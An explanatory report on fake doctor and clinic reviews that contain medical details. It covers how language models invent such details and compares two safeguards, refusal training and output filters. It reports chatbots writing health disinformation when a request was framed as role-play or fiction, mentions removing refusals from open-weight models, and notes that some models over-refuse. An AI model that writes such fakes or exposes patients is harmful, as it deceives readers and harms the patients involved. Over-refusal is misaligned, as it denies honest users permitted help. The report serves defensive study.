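# Safeguarding generative models against fake reviews that contain personal medical details

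## How a fake medical review is written and whose details it can reveal

A fake review presents an experience as the reviewer's own when it never happened or happened to someone else. Reviews of doctors, dentists and clinics are sensitive because they often contain medical details, meaning statements about a person's symptoms, diagnosis, medication, procedure or treatment. A reader may choose a surgeon because of such a statement. If the statement is true of a real person, the review may also reveal something that person had told only to a doctor.

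People wrote fake medical reviews before language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could write them. Researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada studied 35,000 reviews of clinicians in India from 2015 to 2017. According to SFU News' *Fake doctor reviews trusted more than real ones, SFU study finds* (2026), they verified 8,313 fakes posted by providers and clinic staff, some of whom posed as patients. They also found that the fakes contained more medical detail than the genuine reviews.

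Language models have made fake reviews easier to write. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* reported on an analysis of 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services, done in late 2024 by the Transparency Company, which uses software to detect fake reviews. The company judged that nearly 14% of the reviews were likely fake and that AI had written 2.3 million of them, partly or wholly. These totals are rough. The same article cites research by Balázs Kovács of Yale, who found that some AI detectors may misclassify short texts, which are common among reviews.

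Anyone can now ask a model to write a review by an invented patient, or paste in a real patient's record and ask for a review based on it. People disagree about whether this can be prevented, who should do it, and how much prevention would hamper ordinary writing. Much of the disagreement depends on where the medical details come from.

### Why a model supplies details that nobody gave it

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, given the text so far. It picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats. In training, developers run the model on a very large body of writing and adjust its internal numbers so that the words that actually came next get higher probabilities. The university lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) point out that this trains the model to produce a plausible continuation, which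 may not be true.

Suppose someone asks a model for a five-star review of the Larkfield Skin Clinic, an imaginary business, from a happy patient. The request includes no medical details, but reviews of skin clinics tend to mention a skin complaint, and psoriasis is a common one. Once the model has written "psoriasis", it is likely to add how long the patient has had it, so it invents "eleven years" for a patient who doesn't exist.

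A model that writes word by word can still plan ahead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers examined the internal activity of one of the company's models as it completed a rhyming couplet. The model had chosen "rabbit" as the rhyme before it began the second line, and when the researchers suppressed that concept, it ended the line with "habit" instead. A review is much longer than a couplet, but a model might use the same mechanism to steer a sufferer's story towards the cure at its end.

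*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes the exactness of these details to the way developers test their models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that answers "I don't know" when unsure. The guesses tend to be specific, such as "September 30" where "sometime in autumn" would have been safer.

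Kalai and colleagues also trace the errors to an earlier stage, the initial training on large amounts of text. Any language model can be used to classify statements, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate at this classification task. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays or the date a private patient began a drug, a model can classify well only if it has seen the fact. So if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this initial training.

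This account applies to questions with right answers. A request for a review by a nonexistent patient has no right answer, which probably makes the problem harder to train away. A model can learn to say that it does not know someone's birthday, but when any invented story would satisfy the request, there is no missing fact to acknowledge. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gave an example in *In the Matter of Rytr LLC*, a 2024 complaint against an AI writing tool. Given the words "this product" and "dog shampoo", the tool wrote a review in which a delighted dog owner said their pet shed less and smelled better than ever. The complaint led to an order that the FTC has since dropped, as the law firm Fox Rothschild reported in *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026).

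Models also don't often mention what they have had to fill in. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) describes an experiment with questions that lacked some necessary context. Models sometimes asked for clarification, but when they answered instead, they stated an assumption or noted the gap in only 27 of 471 answers (5.7%). More than half of the answers were wrong.

### Deception and exposure

Larkfield could receive five rather different reviews. The clinic's manager has a model write the first, which reads "Friendly staff, short wait" and has no patient behind it. Call it the generic fake. Wanting something more persuasive, the manager asks again and gets the invented patient, with eleven years of psoriasis and a cream that cleared it in six weeks. For the copied chart, the manager pastes in the record of an actual patient, Martin Birkett, and posts the result under his name, complete with the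 drug he takes and the dates of his injections. The false diagnosis appears under the name of Joan Pell, a local teacher with perfectly healthy skin. The manager supplied her name because parents trust her, and the model supplied the rosacea. The last review comes from an honest patient, who did have psoriasis for eleven years, did get better at Larkfield, and chose to say so. (Birkett and Pell are as imaginary as the clinic, but in the example they are real people.)

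A fake medical review deceives readers about who wrote it and what happened to that person. It can also expose the health information of someone whom others can identify from the text, by name or by a combination of facts.

| Review of Larkfield | Deceives readers? | Exposes someone? |
|---|---|---|
| Generic fake | Yes | No |
| Invented patient | Yes | No, barring a chance match with a real patient |
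| Copied chart | Yes | Yes, Martin Birkett |
| False diagnosis | Yes | Yes, in effect: Joan Pell, with a disease she does not have |
| Honest patient | No | Only the author, by his own choice |

The entry for Joan Pell is debatable because she had no secret to leak. But her neighbours cannot know that, and she would have to discuss her health in public to deny the review, so it seems right to count her among the exposed. A safeguard that protects only medical records would not help her.

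A fake review from an invented patient could match an honest patient's review word for word. The only difference would be whether the events happened to the person posting. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, asked people to tell real product reviews from AI-written ones. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing, and language models did no better. Medical reviews might contain more clues than product reviews, but the experiment gives little reason to hope that a reader could spot the invented patient.

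Knowing that a model wrote a review would not prove the review fake, because a real patient may have used one too. ABC News reported that some non-native English speakers say they use AI to get the language of their reviews right. Amazon and Trustpilot said they would accept such help if the review reflects a genuine experience, while Yelp requires reviewers to write their own copy. Aishwarya Deep Shukla, who led the Simon Fraser study, told SFU News that AI helps real patients write fuller and more useful reviews but also helps bad actors produce detailed fakes at scale.

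Each harm also occurs without the other in real cases. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *The company intimidated consumers into removing negative reviews* describes a 2022 lawsuit against Allure Esthetic, a Seattle plastic surgery provider. Former web designers at the company said they had regularly posted fake praise under fictional personas with stock photographs, using a private network connection to hide that the reviews came from the clinic. These reviews misled readers without violating the personas' privacy, because the personas were not real people. Allure later agreed to pay $5 million in a settlement that also covered illegal non-disclosure agreements and doctored photographs. The Attorney General's office said the company must also audit its public reviews and request the removal of every one it was involved in.

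The same lawsuit accused Allure of using real patients' names and birthdates, without their consent, to claim skincare rebates meant for them. That information went into rebate forms, not reviews, but the accusation suggests how easily someone who orders fake reviews and also holds patient records could copy a real chart instead of inventing a patient.

Patient details exposed without deception have usually appeared in clinics' replies to critical reviews. The US health privacy law HIPAA restricts clinics and their contractors from disclosing identifiable health information, which it calls protected health information. The *Notice of Proposed Determination* (2020) from the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the law, concerns a dental practice in North Carolina. A patient had posted a negative Google review under a pseudonym in 2015.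 The practice's public reply gave his full name, when he had visited, the "excruciating pain" that had brought him in and his referral for a root canal. The office proposed a $50,000 penalty, and the reply was still online five years after it was posted. In a similar case, HHS (2023) announced that a New Jersey psychiatry practice had paid $30,000 to settle a complaint over a reply that revealed a patient's diagnosis and mental health treatment. Investigators found that the practice had also disclosed information about three other reviewers.

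Both practices replied openly as themselves, and neither disclosure needed a language model. In the dental case, the patient's pseudonym hid him from strangers, but the practice could still match his complaint to his chart.

### Three sources of a medical detail

A model can invent a medical detail in its output, take it from what the user typed or uploaded, or draw it from its training data or a web search.

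The model invented the eleven years of psoriasis. It copied Martin Birkett's drug and injection dates from the user's own material, which it could do without having any prior information about him. The third source of details is harder to predict. Models can sometimes reproduce particular passages or facts from their training data, which researchers call memorisation, and many can consult outside sources while they write. A patient who once described an illness on a public forum could in principle find that description repeated in a fake review.

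For most private people, though, false details seem to be the more common danger. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to things that do not exist, cites several earlier studies showing that models fabricate more about subjects that seldom appear in their training data, and ordinary patients are among the rarest. Kalai and colleagues asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

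Anthropic found part of the mechanism behind made-up answers in the Claude model it examined. A circuit that makes the model decline questions is on by default, and a feature that responds to familiar names switches it off. The model declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. But if a name is familiar and the model has no other information about the person, the feature can still switch off the refusal, and the model makes up an answer. This might happen with a local teacher whose name has appeared in a newspaper, although Anthropic's examples were questions about people, not requests for reviews.

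A web search does not reliably fix this. *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026) describes a Munich case in which Google's AI-written search summaries tied two publishers to scams. According to the court, the system had mixed them up with other companies and drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. Joan Pell's review contains the same kind of error, except that it ties a patient to a disease.

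A company that runs a model as an online service (a hosted model) can compare the request with the output to see whether a detail came from the user or the model. Birkett's injection dates appear in both, so they came from the user. Pell's rosacea appears only in the output, so the model added it. The company cannot tell from this comparison whether a detail is true or whether the user had any right to it, and readers of the review cannot make the comparison.

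### Where a safeguard can act

The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes AI developers combining safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring so that one failure does less damage. For medical reviews, there are five places to intervene, the last of which is outside the developer's control.

A developer can keep patient records out of the training data, which limits what a model could memorise but does not stop someone from pasting in a chart later. The developer can also train the model to decline when someone asks it to write a patient's review. A separate program can check the finished text and block it or remove the medical details. The provider can also monitor accounts, since someone who requests three hundred patient stories in an afternoon looks suspicious even if each story looks innocent. Finally, the review platform can ask for evidence that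 the reviewer was ever a patient.

Proposals differ on where to intervene. Shukla recommends linking reviews to appointments and authenticating reviewers while letting them stay anonymous to the public. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems are vulnerable to automated fraud unless they have trustworthy proof of purchase. Sherry He, a marketing professor at Michigan State University, told ABC News that platforms should focus on how bad actors behave and not discourage honest customers from using AI. Others want developers to refuse requests for fake reviews, remove the medical details, or keep patient records away from models altogether. Still others care less about where to intervene than about who is legally liable when a fake gets through, because they think liability will push companies to find the right place.

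The choice also depends on how the manager gets access to a model. With a hosted model, the provider can act on the request, the output and the account. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it unsupervised, so its developer sees none of these and can influence its use only through what was built in before release. The review platform receives the finished text in either case.

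## The case for training models to refuse

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain kinds of request. Its main attraction is that if the model declines to write a fake review as a clinic's patient, there is no text for a platform to detect or a reader to believe. The method needs no help from clinics, some of which order the fakes, or from the many sites that publish reviews. The developer changes the model once, and the change applies wherever the review would have been posted.

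Refusal also covers more of the Larkfield fakes than a privacy rule would. A privacy rule would help Martin Birkett but not Joan Pell, whose diagnosis is invented. A model that won't write a patient's review for anyone except the patient would protect both of them, and it would keep readers from seeing the review by the invented patient with eleven years of psoriasis. Birkett would be only partly protected, though, because by the time a hosted model declines, his chart has already reached the company that runs it.

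Preventing a fake may also be much easier than undoing its effects. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated social networks in which AI agents exchange messages, search a miniature web and post articles to it. One agent in each network was told to promote a fabricated claim, for instance that Xiaomi had released a nonexistent wristband. When the researchers removed this agent halfway through and did nothing else, 84.4% of the remaining agents accepted the claim at the end. Articles refuting the claim cut this to 57.1%, and a correction sent directly to every agent cut it to 27.8%.

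The readers in that experiment were copies of a small language model, so the figures may not apply to people choosing a dermatologist. Still, the remedy that worked best was notifying everyone who had read a fake, and it is hard to imagine a review platform doing that.

### From a written rule to a refusal

Developers start with a written policy for the model's behaviour. *Cannot or Should Not?* (Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) traces how these policies became more specific. Under a 2021 framework, an assistant should be "helpful, honest, and harmless", but "harmful" was largely undefined. In 2022, Google DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot had 23 categories of rule. The 2024 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, included the rules "comply with applicable laws" and "protect people's privacy". Both are relevant to Larkfield, but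 a model needs a more specific rule. A workable one might be to help people write about their own experience and to decline to write as a patient who is someone else or doesn't exist.

Companies also publish usage policies, which restrict how customers may use a model and are easy to confuse with the policy used in training. A usage policy lets the company close the manager's account, but the model will still write the review unless someone has trained it not to.

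Next, people or other models turn the rule into examples by writing requests and pairing each with a good and a bad answer. In one example, the manager of a skin clinic asks for a five-star review from a happy patient. The bad answer is a made-up patient's story about psoriasis. In the good answer, the model declines in one sentence and offers to draft a message inviting real patients to leave reviews. The examples must also include an honest patient who describes eleven years of psoriasis and asks for help writing a review. In that case the good answer is the review, and the bad answer is a refusal. Without such examples, the model could learn to over-refuse by declining any request that mentions both a review and a disease.

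Supervised training comes first and uses only the good answers. As in the model's original training, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the words of the good answer more probable after the manager's request. With enough varied examples, the model usually extends the pattern to requests it hasn't seen. But this stage provides only answers to imitate, so it doesn't teach the model that the psoriasis story is worse than a clumsy refusal.

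Preference training supplies that comparison. In the common version, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give any answer a score, r. For each pair of answers, this formula measures how badly the reward model has done:

loss = −log σ(r(good) − r(bad))

The part in brackets is the gap between the two scores. The function σ turns this gap into a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the reward model's estimate of the probability that the good answer is better. A gap of zero gives 0.5. The negative logarithm turns the probability into a penalty, which is close to zero when the probability is near 1 and keeps growing as the probability approaches 0.

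If the refusal scores two points higher than the psoriasis story, σ is about 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, σ is about 0.12 and the loss is about 2.13. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total loss, and the pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most influence. Here, the wrongly ranked pair has about seven times as much influence on the scores as the correctly ranked one.

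The formula uses only the difference between two answers, so an answer has to be better than the alternative but not necessarily good. If developers only compare refusals with fake reviews, a rude refusal will do as well as a helpful one, so they also need pairs that compare one refusal with another.

Once the reward model is reliable, the developer has the main model answer many requests, scores the answers, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Von Recum and colleagues also mention a shortcut, direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. It uses essentially the same formula, but scores an answer by how much more probable the model now makes it than it did before this stage.

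Training a model to refuse requires someone to decide which answers are better. In early work, human annotators picked the less harmful of two answers, so their choices defined harm without a written definition. Later developers had an AI judge compare answers with a written list of principles, known as a constitution. Von Recum and colleagues also describe an OpenAI method that breaks a policy into true-or-false statements about a conversation, such as whether it contains threatening language, and rewards the model when the right statements are true. A rule on fake reviews would suit this method. One statement could be that the answer speaks as a patient, and another that the user has claimed to be that patient.

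Newer training methods teach the model to reason about the policy before it answers. In the method OpenAI calls deliberative alignment, the developer shows a model the policy, has it reason through requests using it, and keeps the good examples. The model then trains on those examples without seeing the policy, so that it learns to recall the relevant rule and work out whether it applies. This could help with the copied chart. The manager may ask for a review without admitting any wrongdoing, but the pasted notes refer to Birkett in the third person and list injection dates the way a nurse would. A model that has only learned to associate the phrase "fake review" with refusal would probably miss these clues.

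Even a well-trained model has little information for deciding whether to refuse. Von Recum and colleagues describe what it learns as a function that takes the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, and outputs a decision to refuse or comply. Neither input shows whether Birkett agreed to publication unless the manager mentions it.

The same researchers distinguish requests that a model should not fulfil from those it cannot fulfil. A request for a patient's review can be both, because the review might deceive readers and the model has no account of the visit. When the model lacks an account, it could respond more gently by asking what happened at the appointment. An honest patient can answer easily. A dishonest manager can answer too, but would have to make up the details instead of leaving that to the model.

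Among the Larkfield fakes, refusing to write "Friendly staff, short wait" achieves almost nothing, because the manager can type those four words without help. Refusing to write the review with the invented patient achieves more, because the model supplies the detail that makes it persuasive.

### How often models refuse in tests

Developers keep most of their training data private, so outsiders mainly learn what models refuse by sending them requests. AIR-Bench 2024 is a set of 5,694 requests that a model should refuse, sorted into 314 risk categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. In its first test of 22 models, average refusal rates ranged from 15% to 89%.

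Those figures are now out of date. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a nonprofit collects evidence on AI companies' safety practices, gives scores retrieved on 31 May 2026. A score of 1 means the model appropriately refused in every case. The table compares the scores for two of the four broad domains with those from November 2025, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025). Fraud falls under societal risks, and privacy under legal and rights-related risks.

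| Company (model in 2025, model in 2026) | Societal, Nov 2025 | Societal, May 2026 | Legal and rights, Nov 2025 | Legal and rights, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.7) | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.5) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Meta (Llama 4 Maverick, none) | 0.72 | – | 0.79 | – |
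| xAI (Grok 4, Grok 4.3) | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek (R1, V4 Pro) | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Z.ai (GLM-4.5-Air, GLM 5.1) | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Alibaba (Qwen3 235B, Qwen3.6 Max) | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Mistral (none, Mistral Large) | – | 0.27 | – | 0.40 |

Most of the weaker performers improved a great deal in seven months, although the models in each row differ in more than their refusal training. Gemini 3.1 Pro's published average for the whole benchmark is 0.77, lower than its score in any of the four domains, which should be impossible if the average covers the same tests. GLM 5.1 had the highest average, 0.94, but the lowest score on XSTest, 0.46. XSTest measures whether a model balances harmlessness with helpfulness, so GLM 5.1 may be refusing too much. Stanford's AIMS page for *AIR-Bench 2024* now covers 66 models and lists the benchmark as saturated,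 which usually means the best models score too near the top for the test to separate them.

The larger problem for Larkfield is that neither the societal score nor the legal score gives a rate for fake reviews or for health data. The societal score mixes fraud with surveillance and other risks, and the legal score mixes privacy with defamation. The benchmark's creators also checked by hand that every request was a genuine violation, but a large part of the difficulty is that a request for a review from a happy patient looks harmless.

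The choice of test matters too. The same index reports results from TrustLLM, a set of tests that covers, among other topics, leaks of private information. GPT-5.5 had the highest privacy score there, at 0.64, against 0.97 for legal and rights-related risks on AIR-Bench. The two scales measure different things, and a reader who saw only the AIR-Bench figure would probably think the privacy problem was nearly solved.

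*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) compares refusals across types of harm, using 200 harmful requests in 14 categories sent to 16 models. Of these requests, 132 came from an existing safety test and 68 from real conversations with chatbots. A model sorted the 3,200 responses, and its labels for whether a response complied matched human labels in 95 of 100 checked cases. Overall, the models complied fully or partly with 21% of requests. The rate of non-compliance was 95% for violent crimes and 92% for sex-related crimes, but only 47% for specialised advice, which covers questions that call for a professional such as a doctor or lawyer.

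A fake review of a skin clinic is very different from violent crime, so the pattern suggests that models will refuse it less reliably. This is an extrapolation, since fake reviews are not one of the 14 categories, and models may refuse requests for advice less often simply because most people who ask for it mean no harm.

Li and colleagues focused mainly on how models refuse. The model gave an ethical reason in 70% of refusals and said it was unable to do the task in 1%. The gentler response, in which the model points out that it knows nothing about the visit, therefore seems to be rare, at least for requests as plainly harmful as these. More encouragingly, in 39% of refusals the model also provided some safer help, similar to the offer to draft an invitation to real patients.

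In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) repeated a 2023 test on six chatbots in late November 2025. They made 90 requests for persuasive health falsehoods, such as the claims that vaccines cause autism or that an alkaline diet cures cancer. Thirty requests were direct, 30 asked the chatbot to write in character and 30 presented the task as fiction. Two reviewers counted a response as disinformation if it stated the falsehood as fact without a correction or disclaimer.

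Claude and ChatGPT produced no disinformation. Gemini resisted every direct request, but it produced disinformation for all 30 requests to write in character and 28 of the 30 requests framed as fiction. Copilot and Meta AI each complied with 14 of the 30 direct requests, and Grok with 19. Since the 2023 test, ChatGPT and Gemini had stopped writing false claims on direct request, while Copilot had gone from refusing every direct request to fulfilling almost half.

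Of the tests, this is the most useful for Larkfield because a review by an invented patient is also written in character. The Gemini result shows that a model can refuse to state a falsehood directly and still write it as someone else's words. The test was easier than a fake review would be, though, because a model can learn in training that vaccines do not cause autism, but it cannot use medical knowledge to determine whether a particular patient's psoriasis cleared up in six weeks. The test also does not isolate the effect of refusal training, since Modi and colleagues used the public chatbots, with any additional filters the companies had put around the models.

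Yu and colleagues needed models to write posts promoting false claims so that they could study how the claims spread. They tried ten models on 540 claims about unfamiliar subjects, and the models almost never refused. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to write 13 of the posts (2.4%) and Claude Opus 5 refused 3 (0.6%). The other eight models, including GPT-5.5, never refused.

The instructions partly explain this. They told the model that it believed the claim and asked for a natural, convincing post, with no hint that anyone would be deceived. Arguing for an assigned position is also an ordinary writing exercise. But the models were not simply fooled. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 directly about the claims, it accepted only 2.6% of them. The models could also have recognised 135 of the 540 claims as false from the text alone, because these were designed to be impossible, for example by contradicting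 a law of physics or a mathematical definition.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, appears in both this study and the one by Li and colleagues. It complied with only 8% of the harmful requests, less often than any of the other 15 models, but it refused none of the 540 fabricated posts. The most likely explanation is that its training taught it to recognise subjects that sound dangerous, and neither a made-up wristband nor a glowing review of a skin clinic does, even if the review includes a diagnosis.

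None of these studies measured how often models refuse to write a fake review containing medical details. Even for fake reviews in general, the evidence on refusal is mostly incidental. For example, participants in a study by Meng and colleagues could not tell real product reviews from AI-written ones, so the researchers must have used a model that agreed to write them. Researchers could test refusal directly with little effort by sending each model the five Larkfield requests, with and without a statement of who is asking, and counting both the fakes it wrote and the honest patients it refused. Until someone does this, the case for refusal rests more on the potential of training than on demonstrated results for reviews.

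### Open-weight models and the value of a default

The usual objection to refusal training is that people can get around it by running a model themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral publish the weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) of their most advanced models, and several other companies publish the weights of less advanced ones. Anyone can use these weights to remove a model's refusals, or download a copy that someone else has already altered.

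This objection is stronger for fake reviews than for some other misuses, because writing a fake review doesn't require the most capable models, the best of which are available only through their developers. The smallest Qwen model that Yu and colleagues used as a fabricator has published weights, and it wrote every post they asked for.

Most people use a model as it comes, though, and publishing the weights doesn't remove the refusals. An open-weight developer can train a model to refuse just as a closed one can. Llama 3.1 8B, which complied least often in the study by Li and colleagues, is open-weight. The GLM series is too, according to the index's entry for Z.ai, and its latest model scored 0.97 in both relevant domains. Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode had the highest compliance rate in Li and colleagues' study, at 38%, and it is also open-weight, so the difference seems to come from training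 and not from whether the weights are public.

A clinic manager who wants a few fake positive reviews will probably use the assistant already on the office computer. If it refuses, the manager could find an altered model and learn to run it, or write the reviews by hand, but either option takes effort and leaves time to reconsider. A developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded, but it can train the next version to refuse more reliably, and many users will switch to that version for unrelated reasons.

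Added effort won't stop everyone. Allure Esthetic's staff in Seattle invented personas and hid where their posts came from, and people that determined might well install a different model. The fakes in the Simon Fraser study also date from before chatbots could help anyone write them. Even if every model refused perfectly, clinics could still write fakes by hand, though more slowly. Refusal would mostly reduce the number of fakes, since a manager who can write three in an evening by hand is unlikely to write three hundred.

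Developers can also keep some control over models that customers alter. Some let customers train their own versions of a model on the developer's servers, where the developer can keep its safety filters active.

A manager without technical skills can get round a refusal more easily by trying another chatbot. In November 2025, someone whose request for a health falsehood was refused by ChatGPT could have taken it to Grok and succeeded about two times in three. One company's refusals therefore protect the public only to the extent that other popular services refuse too. Grok's AIR-Bench scores for societal risks give some reason for hope, as they rose from 0.32 for Grok 4, the model that Modi and colleagues tested, to 0.80 for its successor seven months later. But a manager needs only one convenient service that complies, and Mistral's model still scored 0.27 in May 2026.

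## The case for writing the review but removing medical details

An output filter checks a model's finished text before the user sees it. A company can let its model write the review and use the filter to remove whatever could expose a patient. Removing or blurring sensitive details while keeping the useful content is called sanitisation.

The best argument for a filter is that it doesn't depend on the user's motive. Deciding whether to refuse means guessing whether a patient or a clinic manager is asking, while a filter only checks the text, for example for a person's name beside a diagnosis. Rewording the request got Gemini to write, in character, health falsehoods that it would not state directly, but rewording is much less useful against a program that checks only the output.

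A filter also leaves most ordinary reviews unchanged. Reviews like "Friendly staff, short wait" and most reviews of restaurants and plumbers contain nothing to remove. When a filter makes a mistake, the user may lose a phrase, whereas a mistaken refusal leaves the user with no review at all. The company can also improve the filter without retraining the model.

Two of the Larkfield fakes expose someone, and both contain details a filter could catch. Joan Pell's name next to a disease is reason enough to act, so the filter doesn't have to detect that her rosacea is false. The same applies to Martin Birkett's name next to his drug, even though the drug is real.

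### Finding the details

*Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) notes that working filters often combine hand-written patterns, models that find names, and classifiers that flag sensitive passages. Patterns work well for email addresses and card numbers, which have a fixed format, but no pattern covers every surname.

Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released in April 2026, uses a model instead of patterns. It is free to download and small enough to run on a laptop. According to the model card, OpenAI (2026) converted a small language model from writing text to labelling it. The model reads the words on both sides of each word or word fragment and scores 33 possible labels for it. One label means that the fragment is not private. The other 32 combine eight categories (names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords) with four positions,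 since a fragment can be the beginning, middle, end or whole of a private detail. The program then chooses the sequence of labels that scores best as a whole, which makes it more likely to label "Martin Birkett" as one name than as two unrelated pieces.

Suppose the draft based on Birkett's chart reads: "I'm Martin Birkett. I've been on adalimumab since 14 March, and my psoriasis has gone." (Adalimumab is an injected drug for psoriasis.) Privacy Filter should mark the name and the date, but it has no category for health terms, so the drug and the disease would stay. OpenAI deliberately trained the filter to prioritise personal identifiers and often to keep context that isn't strongly linked to a person. That is sensible for many uses, since the word "psoriasis" alone doesn't expose anyone, but a filter for medical reviews would need another component to find health terms. This could be a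 language model instructed to list them.

A detector can remove too much even within its categories. OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter includes an example of a masked business email. The filter hides the sender's name, email address and phone number, but also a product's launch date, which is hardly personal.

### When ordinary facts identify someone

Removing names is often not enough. If Birkett had pemphigus, a rare blistering disease, and the manager left out his name, the draft might still say that a patient from a particular small town began treatment for pemphigus in March. A filter that works from a list of identifiers checks the disease, the town and the month separately, and each of them fits many people, but the combination may fit only Birkett.

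A better test is to estimate how many people share all the disclosed facts. Privacy researchers call this number k, and a person is safer when k is large. *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for k-anonymity Estimation* (2025) includes instructions for a language model to estimate k for a Reddit post. The model works out what each disclosure implies and selects the facts that are likely to have statistics available. It starts with the population of any place the post mentions, or about 500 million native English speakers if the post mentions no place, and estimates how many of those people match the selected facts.

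*Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) describes a more structured method called BRANCH. A language model puts the facts in order, decides which ones depend on which, and estimates each probability from what it learned about demographics in training. Multiplying everything together gives the expected number of matching people:

k = N × P(fact 1) × P(fact 2, given fact 1) × P(fact 3, given facts 1 and 2) × …

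Here N is the starting population. The word "given" matters because facts about people are often correlated. For example, the paper describes a pregnant nurse in Austin, Texas. Nurses are more likely than the average resident to be women of working age, so multiplying the share of nurses by the share of all residents who are pregnant would underestimate k.

In an example with made-up figures, Birkett has 20,000 people, one in 5,000 has pemphigus, and one in eight of those patients began treatment in March. The expected number of people who fit the description is then k = 20,000 × 1/5,000 × 1/8 = 0.5. Because k is below one, the description would often fit nobody, so if it does fit a real patient, it probably fits only him. If the disease were psoriasis and one person in 50 had it, k would be 50.

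A language model's knowledge of statistics is probably poorest for rare diseases in small towns, where an accurate estimate matters most. The formula also doesn't account for what a reader may already know about the person. A neighbour who remembers that Birkett started missing work in March has far fewer candidates to consider, and the dental practice in North Carolina matched a pseudonymous complaint to a chart without using statistics.

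A user can also give identifying facts one at a time. In *Early Detection of Re-Identification Risk in Multi-Turn Dialogues*, Lee, Park and Son study personal details that seem harmless individually but accumulate over a conversation. A manager might ask for a review in one message, add the town in the next and the month in a third, so a filter has to check the combined text, not just the latest addition.

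Tests of personal-data detectors tend to give little weight to facts such as a person's city or job. *REDACT*, a test set by Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), sorts details into three tiers of sensitivity, with diagnoses in the highest and names in the middle. Cities, nationalities and job titles are in the lowest because they identify someone only in combination with other facts. A filter that acted on only the top two tiers would remove the pemphigus diagnosis but leave the town.

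### Deciding what to do with the draft

Once a filter has flagged the draft about Birkett's psoriasis, it can do one of several things.

| Action | What the manager receives |
|---|---|
| Block | A notice that the draft contained a patient's details, and no review |
| Delete | "I'm [name]. I've been on [drug] since [date], and my [condition] has gone." |
| Generalise | "I've been having treatment for a while, and my skin condition has gone." |
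| Regenerate | A new draft, written under an instruction to omit medical details: "Kind staff, and the treatment worked." |

Blocking gives the strongest protection but has the same drawback as a refusal. Deleting the medical details keeps the sentence structure but leaves blanks that show the manager exactly what to fill in. Generalising the details reads more naturally and tells readers something about the treatment. Regenerating the review should give the smoothest text, but the model may invent new details, so the filter has to check the second draft as well.

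Some privacy tools replace details with realistic fakes instead. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) explores this approach for software that runs on the user's own device. It may work well for documents that people need to share without exposing anyone. In a review, it would protect Birkett by turning him into an invented patient with a different name and dates, but the review would still deceive readers.

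The filter's effect on the other Larkfield reviews depends on its rule. A rule that removes medical details only when they point to a particular person changes the reviews that name Birkett and Pell but leaves the invented patient's review intact. A rule that removes all medical details changes "eleven years of psoriasis" to "a skin condition", and the invented patient's story loses much of what made it persuasive. (Whether the generic fake that remains does less harm is a separate dispute.) But this rule also removes the same words from an honest patient's review, which may be identical to the fake.

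No adjustment to the filter can separate those two reviews, because the difference between them isn't in the text. Detectors recognise the form of a personal detail, so a detector scores well on *REDACT* by flagging the people in its 13,427 records, even though none of them are real. A provider could let the honest patient restore his details by confirming that they are his own, but the manager could give the same confirmation.

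Filters therefore leave ordinary reviews alone under the narrow rule, or when the reviews contain no medical details. Under the broad rule, the protection burdens honest patients who mention such details, and how much depends on how well a program can blur a detail without making the review useless.

### Two studies of sanitised posts

Two related studies used ChatGPT to sanitise text that people had posted online. In *I was diagnosed with* (2024), Alfieri, Ganesh and colleagues used Amazon reviews of a turmeric supplement that people often take for inflammation. They searched 1,193 reviews from 2018, each at least 30 words long, for terms such as "cancer", "surgery" and "was diagnosed". This left 100 reviews. They drew 20 of these at random and added eight reviews without sensitive content.

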